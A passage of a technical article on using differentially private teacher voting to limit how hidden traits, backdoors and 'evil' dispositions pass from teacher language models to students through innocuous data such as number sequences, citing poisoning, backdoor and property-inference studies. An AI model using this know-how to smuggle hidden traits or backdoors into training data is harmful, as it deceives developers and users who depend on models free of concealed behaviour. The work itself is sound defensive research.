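The bound also limits how much removing one teacher can lower the rate of a trait. Suppose students trained at epsilon 0.1 favour owls 60% of the time on average. Removing any one teacher would still leave the rate at 56% or higher, so no single teacher can be the main cause. The developer should look for a trait that many teachers share, which this guarantee does not limit.

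### Several teachers with the same trait

If k teachers favour owls, group privacy replaces epsilon with kε, and δ grows as well:

p ≤ e^(kε) q + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The table still applies if you read its first column as kε. At epsilon 1 per teacher, a second owl-favouring teacher raises the ceiling for the common trait from 33% to 88%, and a third raises it to 96%. At epsilon 0.1 per teacher, the ceiling reaches 33% with ten such teachers, 88% with twenty and 96% with thirty. The growth in δ matters mainly at larger epsilons. At epsilon 1 per teacher, a δ of 0.00001 grows to 0.0009 for five teachers and 0.13 for ten.

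The proof of group privacy changes one teacher at a time, so the guarantee must hold for every ensemble along the way. Data-dependent accounting does not ensure this because it uses the votes of one particular ensemble, so a developer who wants a bound for several teachers needs the worst-case epsilon.

No argument from epsilon alone can lower these ceilings. A procedure that outputs "owl" 32.6% of the time when the teacher is present and 12% of the time otherwise satisfies epsilon 1 exactly. But a developer who knows the shape of the noise can often prove more. For Gaussian noise, a single number μ measures the privacy loss, and *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a formula for the lowest possible rate of misses at each rate of false alarms. In terms of traits, the formula becomes

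p ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The Gaussian formula can give a much lower ceiling. Plain voting with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40 reaches a μ of 0.5 after 200 votes, which satisfies epsilon 2 with a δ of 0.00001. For the common trait, epsilon and δ give a ceiling of 88%, while the Gaussian formula gives 25%. The Gaussian guarantee also weakens more slowly as the group grows, because μ increases in proportion to the number of changed units, which here are teachers. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) restates this property. With two owl-favouring teachers, the Gaussian ceiling is 43%, compared with 98% from epsilon and δ. With four, the Gaussian ceiling is 80%.

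### The same bound for poisoned data

The trait bound closely resembles a published result on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to control what a model learns. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) examines how much an attacker can achieve by changing k training examples. The attacker knows the whole training set and the learning method, but not the noise the method will draw. A cost C measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and J is the average of C over the noise.

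For one changed example and a cost between −1 and 0, they proved that

J(poisoned) ≥ e^ε · J(clean) − δ.

This is the trait bound when C is minus the trait rate. For a cost C between 0 and 1, they proved that J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε)(J(clean) − δ), and setting C to one minus the trait rate gives the companion bound. The only other change is that "teacher" replaces "training example".

Ma and colleagues also used the result to calculate a lower bound on how many examples an attacker must change. When δ is 0, multiplying a trait's rate by τ takes at least (ln τ)/ε changes. Raising the rate from 12% to 60% would therefore take at least 17 teachers when ε is 0.1 and at least two when ε is 1.

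Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) call the bound loose in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* Their own attacks on two kinds of private learner fell short of what the theory allows. A loose bound is still valid, but it is a poor forecast, so a student with an upper bound of 88% may show no trace of the trait.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to that of teachers in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. Here, the server limits the size of each participant's update and adds noise to the sum, so the privacy unit is a whole participant. An attacker may alter both the local data and the local model. Xie and colleagues proved upper and lower limits on the success of k attackers,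 whatever method the attackers use. A participant is much like a teacher, although it contributes changes to the model's weights instead of votes.

They also proved a condition under which the model's most likely answer stays the same. Suppose that without the unwanted teachers a student names dogs 60% of the time and owls 12%. With δ at 0, dogs are certain to stay ahead as long as the number of changed teachers is below

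ln(0.60/0.12)/(2ε).

At epsilon 0.1 this allows eight teachers, and at epsilon 1 it allows none. Lowering epsilon does not always help, because the extra noise can shrink the gap between the two answers. In experiments on images and tweets, the guarantee for the most likely answer was best at a moderate epsilon. The limit on the attackers' success always improved as epsilon fell, and was generally tight when there were few attackers or the attack was strong.

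*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used poisoning attacks to measure how private differentially private training really was. A developer could test for traits in the same way by planting an owl-favouring teacher and running the whole pipeline many times with and without it. If the planted teacher raised the average rate from 12% to 60%, the pipeline's true epsilon would be at least 1.6 for a negligible δ. A stated epsilon of 1 would then be wrong, probably because of a mistake in the code or the accounting.

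### The objection that privacy is no defence

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that privacy by itself does not protect a model from poisoning. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. To attack a test image, they replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of it. For the private version of the classifier, they added noise to the function that training minimises.

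The vulnerability score divides the attacked private model's extra error on the target image by the attacked ordinary model's extra error, both measured relative to an ordinary model without poisoning. The score is 0 for a perfect defence and 1 for a useless one. Stronger privacy made the target images more likely to be misclassified, raising the median score from 9.2 at epsilon 2 to 16.5 at epsilon 1 and 27.3 at epsilon 0.5.

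Much of this damage came from the noise rather than the attack. Accuracy on 3s and 5s fell from 97.2% at epsilon 2 to 91.4% at epsilon 0.5. The images easiest to poison were also the ones the private models most often misclassified without poisoning.

Oprea and Jagielski point out that this does not contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data. The comparison with an ordinary model is different, and matters more to a developer deciding whether to use private training. The theoretical guarantee is also weak in this experiment because five examples were changed. Even at epsilon 0.5, group privacy allows an outcome's probability to change by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12.

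For traits, the objection shows that the baseline q has to be the trait rate of a student trained on the same noisy votes without the unwanted teacher, which may differ from an ordinary student's rate. If the noise alone raised the rate from 12% to 20%, the ceiling at epsilon 1 would rise from 33% to 54%. The size of the effect in this experiment probably does not carry over, because noise in a vote may well behave differently from noise in a training objective. But a developer should still measure the baseline with the noise switched on.

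The second half of the objection is about why private training has sometimes resisted poisoning. Private training usually clips each example's gradient, which limits how much one example can change the model, and then adds noise. Oprea and Jagielski found that clipping without noise was more robust than ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases, depending on the clipping limit, so they suggest that clipping explains much of the earlier success. In an ensemble, giving each teacher one vote plays the same role as clipping. It may provide much of the protection in practice, but without noise it does not give a differential privacy guarantee.

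### Hidden signals and other training data

The proof of the trait bound does not depend on what the training data looks like, so the bound is the same whether a signal is hidden in a number sequence or visible.

The developer doesn't need to know the trait either. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that some existing preventive methods depend on knowing which trait the teacher is passing on. One example is inoculation prompting, which adds the system prompt that produces the trait to the training examples. The trait bound applies equally to a backdoor with an unknown trigger and to a shift in a student's internal activations that no test question reveals. It also covers many traits at once. If a teacher has fifty unwanted traits, the students that show at least one of them form a single set, and the same epsilon applies to that set.

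The guarantee also holds if the student trains on any amount of other data, as long as that data is the same with and without the teacher. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe the promise to each person as holding "no matter what other studies, data sets, or information sources, are available". Web pages, textbooks and the output of an unrelated model are all part of F. Even a dataset designed to amplify the hidden signal could not push the student past the ceiling.

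Other data can change the ceiling, because it changes the rate without the teacher. If a collection of bird-watching forums raised that rate to 50%, the ceiling at epsilon 1 would be 82%. Text that the owl-favouring teacher wrote earlier is not fixed data, because a different teacher would have written different text.

### Choosing the unit and closing other routes

The bound holds only if the teacher can influence the student solely through the released votes. The student can start from the same base model as the teachers because that model is the same in both ensembles, even though subliminal learning works best when the base model is shared. The student cannot start from an average of the fine-tuned teachers' weights, and it can train on their raw token probabilities only if the privacy accounting includes them.

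Prompts and filters are easier to overlook. A developer might ask one of the teachers to write the prompts, or to grade the released text and discard the worst of it. That teacher would then influence the student outside the vote, in a way epsilon does not limit. Reading the exact votes and dropping prompts on which the teachers disagree has the same flaw, which is why Papernot and colleagues add noise to their agreement check. A separate model can do these jobs without weakening the bound, but the bound does not limit the influence of that model's own traits.

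The guarantee for one teacher also assumes that replacing it leaves the others unchanged. If ten teachers trained on text that the owl-favouring teacher wrote, changing that teacher changes all eleven, and group privacy applies with k = 11. If one company supplies five of the teachers, a developer worried about that company should treat the five as one unit. An epsilon of 0.2 per teacher then becomes an epsilon of 1 for the company. Some methods support guarantees for several units at once, as Ponomareva and colleagues note, so a developer could report one epsilon per teacher and a larger one per company.

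The ceiling also depends on what "without the teacher" means. If a stated epsilon of 1 covers only adding or removing a teacher, replacing an owl-favouring teacher with an ordinary one counts as two changes. Epsilon then becomes 2, and the ceiling for the common trait rises from 33% to 88%.

The most serious mistake would be to read a guarantee about records as a guarantee about teachers. In PATE, one epsilon covers both, but in most other private text generators it does not. In Amin and colleagues' method, for example, changing a record affects only one prompt, but all the prompts go to the same model, so changing that model affects all of them.

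*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions from a company's database. Its neighbouring datasets differ in one database record, while the model stays the same. If one record can change any token's raw score by at most Δ, the epsilon for each token is at most 2Δ divided by the sampling temperature. A high temperature can make this bound small, but it limits only what the answers reveal about a record. A model that favoured owls would favour them with or without that record, and a student trained on its answers could inherit the preference in full.

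Group privacy can convert a guarantee about documents into one about teachers, but the resulting guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. Suppose 100 teachers each write 1,000 documents, and a developer trains the student on all of them with an epsilon of 1 per document. Group privacy multiplies epsilon by the number of documents, so epsilon for a whole teacher is 1,000. The developer would do better to make the teacher the unit of the guarantee, either by voting or by limiting each teacher's total contribution to the student's weights, as the server does in federated learning.

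## Why the guarantee does not cover traits the teachers share

Differential privacy limits what one unit adds to a result, but not what the result reveals about all the units together. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates this with a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen just as much without her data, because the other records show the same link. Differential privacy doesn't protect Mary from this finding, and Dwork did not intend it to, since such findings are the purpose of the study.

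Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) describe the same limit for secrets that appear in many people's data, in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. For example, a person's genome reveals a lot about close relatives, so deleting one person's record leaves much of the information in their relatives' records.

The guarantee does not limit a trait that every teacher has. Suppose 100 teachers are all fine-tuned copies of one base model that favours owls. Replacing one of them with an ordinary teacher leaves 99 that favour owls. If the student names owls in 60% of its answers either way, the result is consistent even with an epsilon of 0. The same happens if the developer gives every teacher the same system prompt or first trains them all on the same dataset. These choices affect all 100 teachers, and group privacy for 100 teachers gives no useful limit even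 at an epsilon of 0.1 each.

### How a shared trait looks in the vote

Teachers may agree on an answer because they have all learned the task or because they share a quirk. In both cases one answer leads by a wide margin, so the noise rarely overturns it and it passes an agreement threshold. Data-dependent accounting also assigns a small privacy loss to the vote in either case. Hot PATE's transfer requirement guarantees that a widely shared answer can reach the student.

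Plain voting can also strengthen a weak tendency. Suppose the next number is either 4 or 7. Ordinary teachers choose 7 half the time, and teachers that favour owls choose it 55% of the time. The developer adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to each number's vote count. With one owl-favouring teacher among 100, the chance that 7 wins rises from 50% to 50.2%. If all 100 favour owls, 7 wins about 69% of the time, so it appears more often in the released numbers than in any single teacher's. If identical teachers shared their randomness, they would still produce 7 in about 55% of draws, so the tendency would be passed on but not amplified. Real hidden signals are probably more complicated than a preference for one number, so a vote may preserve them less well.

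### Attacks on properties of a whole dataset

Privacy researchers know this gap mainly through property inference attacks, also called distribution inference, in which someone with access to a trained model estimates a statistic of its whole training set, such as the share of women among a hospital's patients. Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, trace the first such attack to Ateniese and colleagues in 2015. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, write that the attacks are "difficult to distinguish from the intrinsic purpose of statistical machine learning", because a model is meant to capture statistical properties of its data.

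In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) extended the attacks to language models. They fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to recover the share of female patients and the shares of conversations about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth. The simpler of their two attacks prompts the model with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and counts how many replies have the property. It was highly effective when the model had been trained on both the patients' messages and the doctors' answers. The other attack fine-tunes many models on data with known shares, then uses their outputs to train a predictor that estimates the share from how often certain words appear.

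Huang and colleagues concede that a model can hardly avoid revealing a property correlated with its task, but add that the properties people want to hide are often unrelated to the task. Many traits are also unrelated to the task. For example, a preference for owls does not help a model continue number sequences, so a procedure could in principle hide the preference and keep the skill.

### Hiding a chosen property

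Two proposed remedies do this for datasets. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, build on a general framework called Pufferfish. The developer lists possible secrets about the data, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and the probability distributions that might have produced the data. For every listed pair s and s′, every listed distribution θ and every set S of outputs, the procedure M must satisfy

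P[M(X) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X) ∈ S | s′, θ] + δ.

This has the same form as differential privacy, but s and s′ are now facts about the whole dataset X, which is itself random.

Attribute privacy has two versions. With teachers as the records, the first would hide a property of the dataset, such as how many of these 100 teachers favour owls. The second would hide a property of the population behind the dataset, such as how strongly the process that made the teachers tends to produce ones that favour owls.

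For a released number F, the amount of noise depends on Δ, the largest change in F's expected value when one secret in a pair replaces the other. If F is roughly Gaussian under each secret, the noise needs a variance of

2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε² − V,

where V is the smallest variance F already has once the secret is fixed. If this is negative, F needs no noise. A statistic unrelated to the secret therefore costs nothing to release.

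In the 4-or-7 vote, switching from no owl-favouring teachers to 100 raises the expected count for 7 from 50 to 55, so Δ is 5. At an epsilon of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, releasing one count requires noise with a standard deviation of about 24 votes. But building a training set takes many rounds of voting, and the hidden signal adds up across them. With 10,000 such counts, the noise on each would need a standard deviation of about 2,400 votes, far more than the 100 votes the teachers cast in each round.

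Chen and Ohrimenko use a second definition, distribution privacy. The developer lists pairs of distributions that could have generated the dataset, and every output must be almost equally likely under both distributions in a pair. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) proves that any Pufferfish guarantee can be rewritten as a distribution privacy guarantee and vice versa, so the difference is largely practical. Distribution privacy needs a statistical model of only the properties to be hidden, while the population version of attribute privacy needs one for every attribute.

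They tested their methods on 1994 US census records. The task was to publish five statistics, such as average age and working hours, about groups of 100 people without revealing whether 45% or 55% of a group earned more than $50,000. An attacker guessed correctly 75% of the time when the statistics had no noise, and close to 50% of the time at an epsilon of 0.1. Naming the property in advance let their basic method use much less noise than group privacy for all 100 people. At an epsilon of 1, the average error in the statistics was 35 with the basic method and about 1,540 with group privacy.

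Some of their methods reduce the noise further by adding it only in the direction the statistics move when the secret changes. For the 10,000 counts, this would mean shifting them all together by one random amount, towards or away from the owl pattern. Each count would move by about 24 votes instead of 2,400. But the trait moves each count by only 5 votes, so the student could end up liking owls more than the teachers do, or disliking them. The guarantee would make the student's preference nearly independent of the teachers' preference without making the student neutral.

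Either remedy would also give up the trait bound's main advantage, which is that it holds for traits nobody has identified. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) notes that the framework requires the user to specify what needs protection. The developer would therefore have to name the trait and know how ensembles vote with and without it. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that a domain expert can supply this knowledge. They also prove that moderate errors in the expert's model only weaken the guarantee, but an expert cannot model a trait that nobody has noticed.

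Hiding everything the teachers have in common would also keep the student from learning the task. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) finds a similar limit in advertising, where any minimally useful system must reveal something new about its audiences.

### Unusual records and unusual teachers

Average results can also hide differences in how well differential privacy protects particular groups. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, looked for such differences in clinical notes, posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation. They chose a pool of records, such as the most unusual ones, those with rare labels, or a random sample. They added one record from the pool to the private data in about half of the trials and none in the rest. A generator then produced synthetic text, and an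 attacker tried to tell from the text whether a given record had been included. The audit covered three generators and five privacy levels, with 100 synthetic datasets for each setting.

The attacker's score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For a generator fine-tuned on the private records, the average score on unusual records fell from 0.80 without differential privacy to 0.59 with it. At an epsilon of 4, pools of unusual records scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher than random pools in every comparison on this generator. When Sun and colleagues mixed unusual and random records in one pool of side-effect posts, the unusual records scored about 0.13 higher. Across all private settings, a tenth of the records typically accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, although leakage was similarly concentrated in some generators without added noise.

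The scores probably overstate the leakage that remains. The attacker had 32 ways of comparing a record with the synthetic text, and the audit reports the score of whichever worked best. The best of 32 would probably score somewhat above 0.5 even if nothing leaked.

Each trial added only one record, so the audit measured how evenly differential privacy protects individual records. By analogy, a teacher unlike the others may have a more detectable effect on the student than a typical teacher does, though still within the guarantee's limit for one teacher. To measure the influence of a shared trait, an audit would have to add or remove all the teachers that share it at once.

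### Teachers with related traits

A bound for several teachers depends on how many of them promote the trait, and counting only those with exactly the same trait can undercount them. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told each teacher to favour one of 30 colours, trained a student on that teacher's unrelated output, and measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30 colours. The results form a 30-by-30 table, with a row for each teacher's colour and a column for each colour the student could name. They repeated this with cities and animals, five language models and several kinds of training data.

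A teacher that favours emerald can raise the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of the 900, at least one of the traits that gained more was closely related to the teacher's, such as a colour of similar hue.

In an extreme example, the student of a vermilion-favouring teacher was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to name vermilion, but more than 50,000 times as likely to name red. The factor for red can be this large only because the control student was very unlikely to name red. The untrained model strongly preferred blue, which took 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours. Because both factors are relative to the control student, they do not show how often the vermilion teacher's student names red.

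Suppose an ensemble includes four teachers that favour green, emerald, jade and lime respectively. All four may push the student towards green, though only one favours green itself. The one-teacher ceiling still limits the effect of replacing any one of them. But a developer who wants to compare the student with a student trained without any push towards green must count all four teachers.

Teachers with unrelated favourites can still share an effect. Early in training, blue had become less likely for the students of 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had become more likely. However, the effects of different traits may not simply add up. Zhao and Zhong also gave single teachers two favourite colours. In 58% of the pairs whose colours shifted the model's internal activations in opposing directions, one colour ended above the control and the other below it. They did not test a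 vote among several teachers.

A developer might find related teachers by comparing how each one's number probabilities shift relative to those of a neutral model. In tests on Qwen2.5, the similarity of these shifts correlated with the pattern of transfer between traits at 0.28 to 0.72. The developer could then treat similar teachers as one unit without identifying what they share. If this grouping changed how the teachers voted, the privacy accounting would have to include it.

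### Mixed origins and reference models

Using teachers of different origins could reduce the number that share any one source of bias. System prompts and fine-tuning data are fairly easy to vary, but base models are not. If 100 teachers come from five base models, 20 from each, an epsilon of 0.1 per teacher becomes 2 per base model, and the ceiling for the common trait is 88%. Giving each base model a single vote would leave only five votes, far too few to stand out from a useful amount of noise.

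The reply also assumes that different base models have different traits. Developers often train on overlapping web text, and sometimes on the output of each other's models, so their models may share traits. Using teachers from different base models may work better against hidden signals than against openly expressed preferences. Subliminal learning mostly fails between unrelated base models, so their number patterns are unlikely to reinforce one another in a vote. A preference that several base models express openly would still win votes.

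Another reply is to hold the student close to a trusted reference model that does not have the trait. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, consider a similar defence that makes a model behave as if its training data had a different mix of, say, male and female patients. They note that this requires a model trained on such data, which is usually unavailable, so they instead give the finished model extra training until its outputs show a chosen ratio. A developer could similarly train a student until it names owls only 12% of the time, but would first have to know that the student favours owls. The training might also change only the answers, so that Vo and colleagues' students stopped mentioning owls while their internal activations still reflected the preference.

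PMixED already limits how far the teachers' combined output can move from a public model, even if every teacher has the same trait. But the limit applies to each token separately, so small differences can add up over a long text. It also doesn't filter out any traits of the public model itself.

A reference model as capable as the teachers would make the teachers unnecessary, because the developer could train the student on the reference model directly. If the reference model is less capable, the teachers differ from it in skills as well as traits, so limiting the difference limits how much of both the student inherits.

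## How much synthetic text a privacy budget can cover

Every token the teachers vote on adds to the privacy loss, so a given epsilon covers only a limited amount of text. Amin and colleagues proved a formula that gives this limit in advance for the method that averages clipped scores. They wrote it for private prompts, but the proof uses only the clipped scores, so the formula also holds for separately trained teachers that all vote on every token.

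### The cost of each token

Without public tokens, the total privacy loss is

ρ = r · ½ · (c/(sτ))².

Here r is the number of tokens, c the clipping bound, s the number of teachers and τ the sampling temperature. The quantity ρ (rho) comes from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which the losses from successive tokens simply add up. For any chosen δ, it converts to

ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)).

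With 100 teachers, a clipping bound of 10 and a temperature of 2, c/(sτ) is 0.05, so each token adds 0.00125 to ρ. At a δ of one in a million, an epsilon of 3 corresponds to a ρ of 0.147, so the budget covers about 118 tokens, or one short paragraph. A tighter conversion in the same theorem allows about 148.

Doubling the number of teachers quadruples the amount of text the budget covers, because s is squared. A training set still needs a very large ensemble. Cloud and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number sequences, or 300,000 tokens assuming 30 tokens per sequence. Generating that much text would take about 5,000 teachers at an epsilon of 3, or 4,500 with the tighter conversion.

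These figures are for adding or removing one teacher. Replacing one teacher with another can change each average score by twice as much, which quadruples ρ. At the same epsilon, 100 teachers could then generate only 29 tokens, and the 10,000 sequences would require about 10,000 teachers.

An epsilon of 3 looks nearly useless against a common trait, since it lets a rate of 12% rise to 96%. But working from ρ directly gives a much lower ceiling. Let p be the trait rate with a certain teacher and q the rate without it. The definition of ρ implies that, for every α above 1,

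p^α · q^(1−α) ≤ e^(α(α−1)ρ).

The best choice of α gives

p ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/q) − √ρ)²),

provided that ρ is less than ln(1/q). At an epsilon of 3, the ceiling for the common trait falls from 96% to 32%. The table applies both formulas to the removal of one teacher.

| Epsilon | Tokens from 100 teachers | Tokens from 1,000 teachers | Teachers needed for 300,000 tokens | Ceiling if the rate is 12% without the teacher |
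|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1,400 | 14,700 | 17% |
| 3 | 118 | 11,800 | 5,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 1,080 | 108,000 | 1,700 | 92% |

For replacement, the ceiling in the middle row is 62%. A developer would need about 5,200 teachers to guarantee that replacing one with a biased teacher keeps the average rate below 60%, the level that students exceeded in the number-sequence experiments. No one is likely to train that many separate language models for a corpus of this size.

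### Why private prompts go further

Amin and colleagues generated thousands of documents at an epsilon of 1, using batches of only a few hundred to about 2,000 prompts. They could do this because the batches are disjoint, so r in the formula counts only the tokens generated from one batch.

With the settings above, a batch of 250 prompts can produce about 736 tokens at an epsilon of 3. One of the datasets has 120,000 news articles, enough for 480 such batches, or about 350,000 tokens. More records would allow more batches, and so more text, without raising epsilon.

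Splitting a fixed number of teachers into k panels divides the total amount of text they can write by k, because each teacher's influence is easier to detect in a smaller panel. At an epsilon of 3, a single panel of 1,000 teachers can write about 11,800 tokens, while ten panels of 100 can write 118 tokens each, or 1,180 in total.

The same is true of prompts. If all 120,000 articles voted on every token, the formula would allow about 170 million tokens, but the model would have to run 120,000 times per token. Using batches saves computation but gives up much of the privacy budget. This makes sense when private records are plentiful and a new "teacher" is only another prompt, but not when each teacher is a separately trained model.

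### Making each token cheaper

Public tokens seem to offer an easy saving. If only a fifth of the 300,000 tokens needed the private vote, the formula above would require about 2,260 teachers instead of 5,000. But the check that compares the teachers' average prediction with the public one also costs privacy. The full theorem adds a second term:

ρ = r · (½ · (c/(sτ))² + 2/(sσ)²),

where r now counts only the private tokens and σ is the scale of the noise in the check. Amin and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, the check costs four times as much as the vote it precedes, so each private token costs five times as much as before. With one private token in five, the saving disappears completely and the corpus needs 5,000 teachers again. At 0.3 it needs about 3,800, but the noisier check makes more mistakes about which tokens are safe to take from the public model. At 0.1 it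 needs 9,300.

*InvisibleInk* reports tests of the method in which about a quarter of the tokens came from the private prompts. But with batches of 31 or fewer, the check used up the whole privacy budget before the method had written anything, even at an epsilon of 10.

Their own method, which clips only the difference between each private score and the public model's score, is more promising. In their tests on clinical notes, a clipping bound of about 1 left more than 95% of these differences unchanged, while clipping the raw scores required a bound of about 8. The formula is otherwise the same. With a bound of 1 and their recommended temperature of about 1, generating the 300,000 tokens would take about 1,000 teachers, or 2,000 to cover replacement. Fine-tuned teachers might differ from the public model more than a prompted copy does, and tight clipping would then remove some of what they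 had learned.

Number sequences might allow even tighter clipping. Dubiński and colleagues restricted their student's training targets to the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences. If a developer excluded all other tokens from the vote, the scores would no longer need a wide range to keep nonsense words unlikely.

Data-dependent accounting can save more when the teachers agree. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) sorted private records by topic so that each batch contained similar ones, then took the median of the clipped scores instead of the average. If most teachers give a token nearly the same score, removing one teacher hardly moves the median. On news articles, the median method generated as many tokens as averaging did at an epsilon of 10, with a reported epsilon of 2.40. When averaging used an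 epsilon of 3, the reported epsilon for the median method was 1.22. Both figures exclude an epsilon of 0.1 for the sorting.

However, a limit on how much of a trait the student inherits has to cover every dataset the procedure might have released, including those most likely to pass on the trait. These smaller figures do not provide such a limit, because each depends on the generated text as well as the private records and so describes only the dataset that was released.

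*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* is closer to a fixed panel. Its method, AdaPMixED, keeps PMixED's separately fine-tuned models but calculates the privacy loss from their actual predictions. For each token, it removes each model in turn and records the largest change in the averaged prediction. On Wikipedia articles, 99,840 predictions used a total epsilon of 5.248. Under the worst-case formula for averaging, 100 teachers would reach an epsilon of about 200 for that many tokens.

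AdaPMixED also has a check, but it works in the opposite direction from the one Amin and colleagues use. It uses the public model's prediction when the private models' predictions differ strongly from it, because those predictions would use the most privacy budget. In a test with 9,728 predictions, the check sent 1,026 to the public model and lowered epsilon only from 0.960 to 0.924. Most of the reduction from the original PMixED's epsilon of 4.399 came from the accounting.

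This is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know what would happen without one of the current teachers. Like other data-dependent figures, though, it does not cover new teachers or the removal of several. The 99,840 predictions were also for the next word of existing articles, not for text that the ensemble was writing. *InvisibleInk* adapted AdaPMixED to write text, and a small ensemble sometimes used up its privacy budget after about ten tokens.

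A developer can use privacy budget once instead of on every token. *SynBench* describes token-by-token private generation as impractical at large scale and instead includes EPSVec, a method that summarises the private records as one direction in the model's activations. EPSVec adds noise to that direction once, then uses it to steer as much text as the developer wants. Teachers could perhaps contribute to such a direction too, each with a limited weight. A simpler option is to have the teachers produce a small corpus by voting, then train a new model on it to write the rest. This post-processing uses no more of the privacy budget, but the quality of the small corpus limits the quality of the new model's text.

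### How much text a trait needs

At an epsilon of 3, the 118 tokens from 100 teachers would make about four number sequences. No experiment has shown a trait passing through so little data. So at this size, the student is protected mainly because it has almost nothing to learn from, which also prevents it from learning the task.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how trait transfer changes with the amount of training data in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They gave teachers a preference for one of 16 animals or 16 plants, had them write number sequences, and trained students on different amounts of these sequences. They compared each student with a control trained on the same amount of data from a neutral teacher, and checked whether the teacher's favourite had gained more than every alternative on a fixed list.

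This was true for 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. Plants needed more data, with 2 of 16 at 10,000 examples and 11 of 16 at 100,000. Small datasets often produced a related preference instead. For example, the student of a teacher that favoured tigers leaned towards lions. This may partly explain why Zhao and Zhong so often found that some other trait had gained more than the teacher's own.

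Harmful behaviour also grew with the number of training examples. One teacher had a system prompt telling it to be evil, and its students were again trained only on numbers. On 300 test questions, language-model judges rated 2.0% of the control's answers unsafe. For students of the evil teacher, the rate was 10.7% after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Human judges gave slightly higher figures, reaching 38.0% after 40,000 examples. Testing a student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss much of the harmful behaviour that the full dataset would pass on.

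The growth came from new examples rather than longer training. When Dong and colleagues held the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were distinct, transfer rose with the number of distinct rows. Privacy loss also depends on the number of distinct rows, because repeating a row the teachers have already written is post-processing, which adds no privacy loss. A developer with a small voted corpus can therefore train on it many times without weakening the guarantee, and the experiment suggests that this would strengthen a hidden trait less than fresh data would.

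More data also weakened the protection that comes from using different base models. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, removed every mention of the name from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the rest. In all four cases, the student ranked the teacher's assigned identity first after 50,000 or 100,000 examples. A panel of teachers with different base models may therefore offer less protection when the corpus is large than experiments with 10,000 examples suggest.

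The type of data matters as much as the amount. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on about 90,000 rows of numbers, along with the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens, and it inherited the teacher's backdoor of answering in French after a female name. They then trained another student on 4.5 million rows of numbers without the probabilities. This student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% of prompts with the female names used to train the backdoor and fell to 8.5% by the end. It never answered in French after male names. The fiftyfold difference in data is only a rough guide, because the second result comes from a single student whose teacher acquired the backdoor in a different way.

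A voted corpus contains only sampled tokens, because also publishing the averaged probabilities would break the privacy guarantee. A backdoor like this one can therefore reach the student only through sampled tokens, which transmit it more slowly than probabilities would. At 30 tokens a row, producing 4.5 million rows would take about 107,000 teachers at an epsilon of 3. Within that budget, a panel of realistic size would probably write too little text to pass on this backdoor, even if every teacher had it.

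Other traits transfer with far less text. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. Students trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on the counting test, and to 59.8% when both models' fine-tuning changed only their attention layers. But when the skill was predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, which the student could not do at all beforehand, sampled text taught it only the format of the answers. Strengthening an ability the student already has seems to take much less data than teaching it a new one, which is a reason to worry more about latent bad habits than about elaborate triggers.

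### What the votes reveal within the budget

Spending a whole privacy budget can reveal a lot about the panel of teachers without revealing how any one teacher voted. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on PATE's image classifiers. The attacker sends the same image repeatedly and records how often each label comes back. Since the noise is fresh each time, labels with more votes win more often. The attacker then searches for the vote counts that best explain the observed frequencies.

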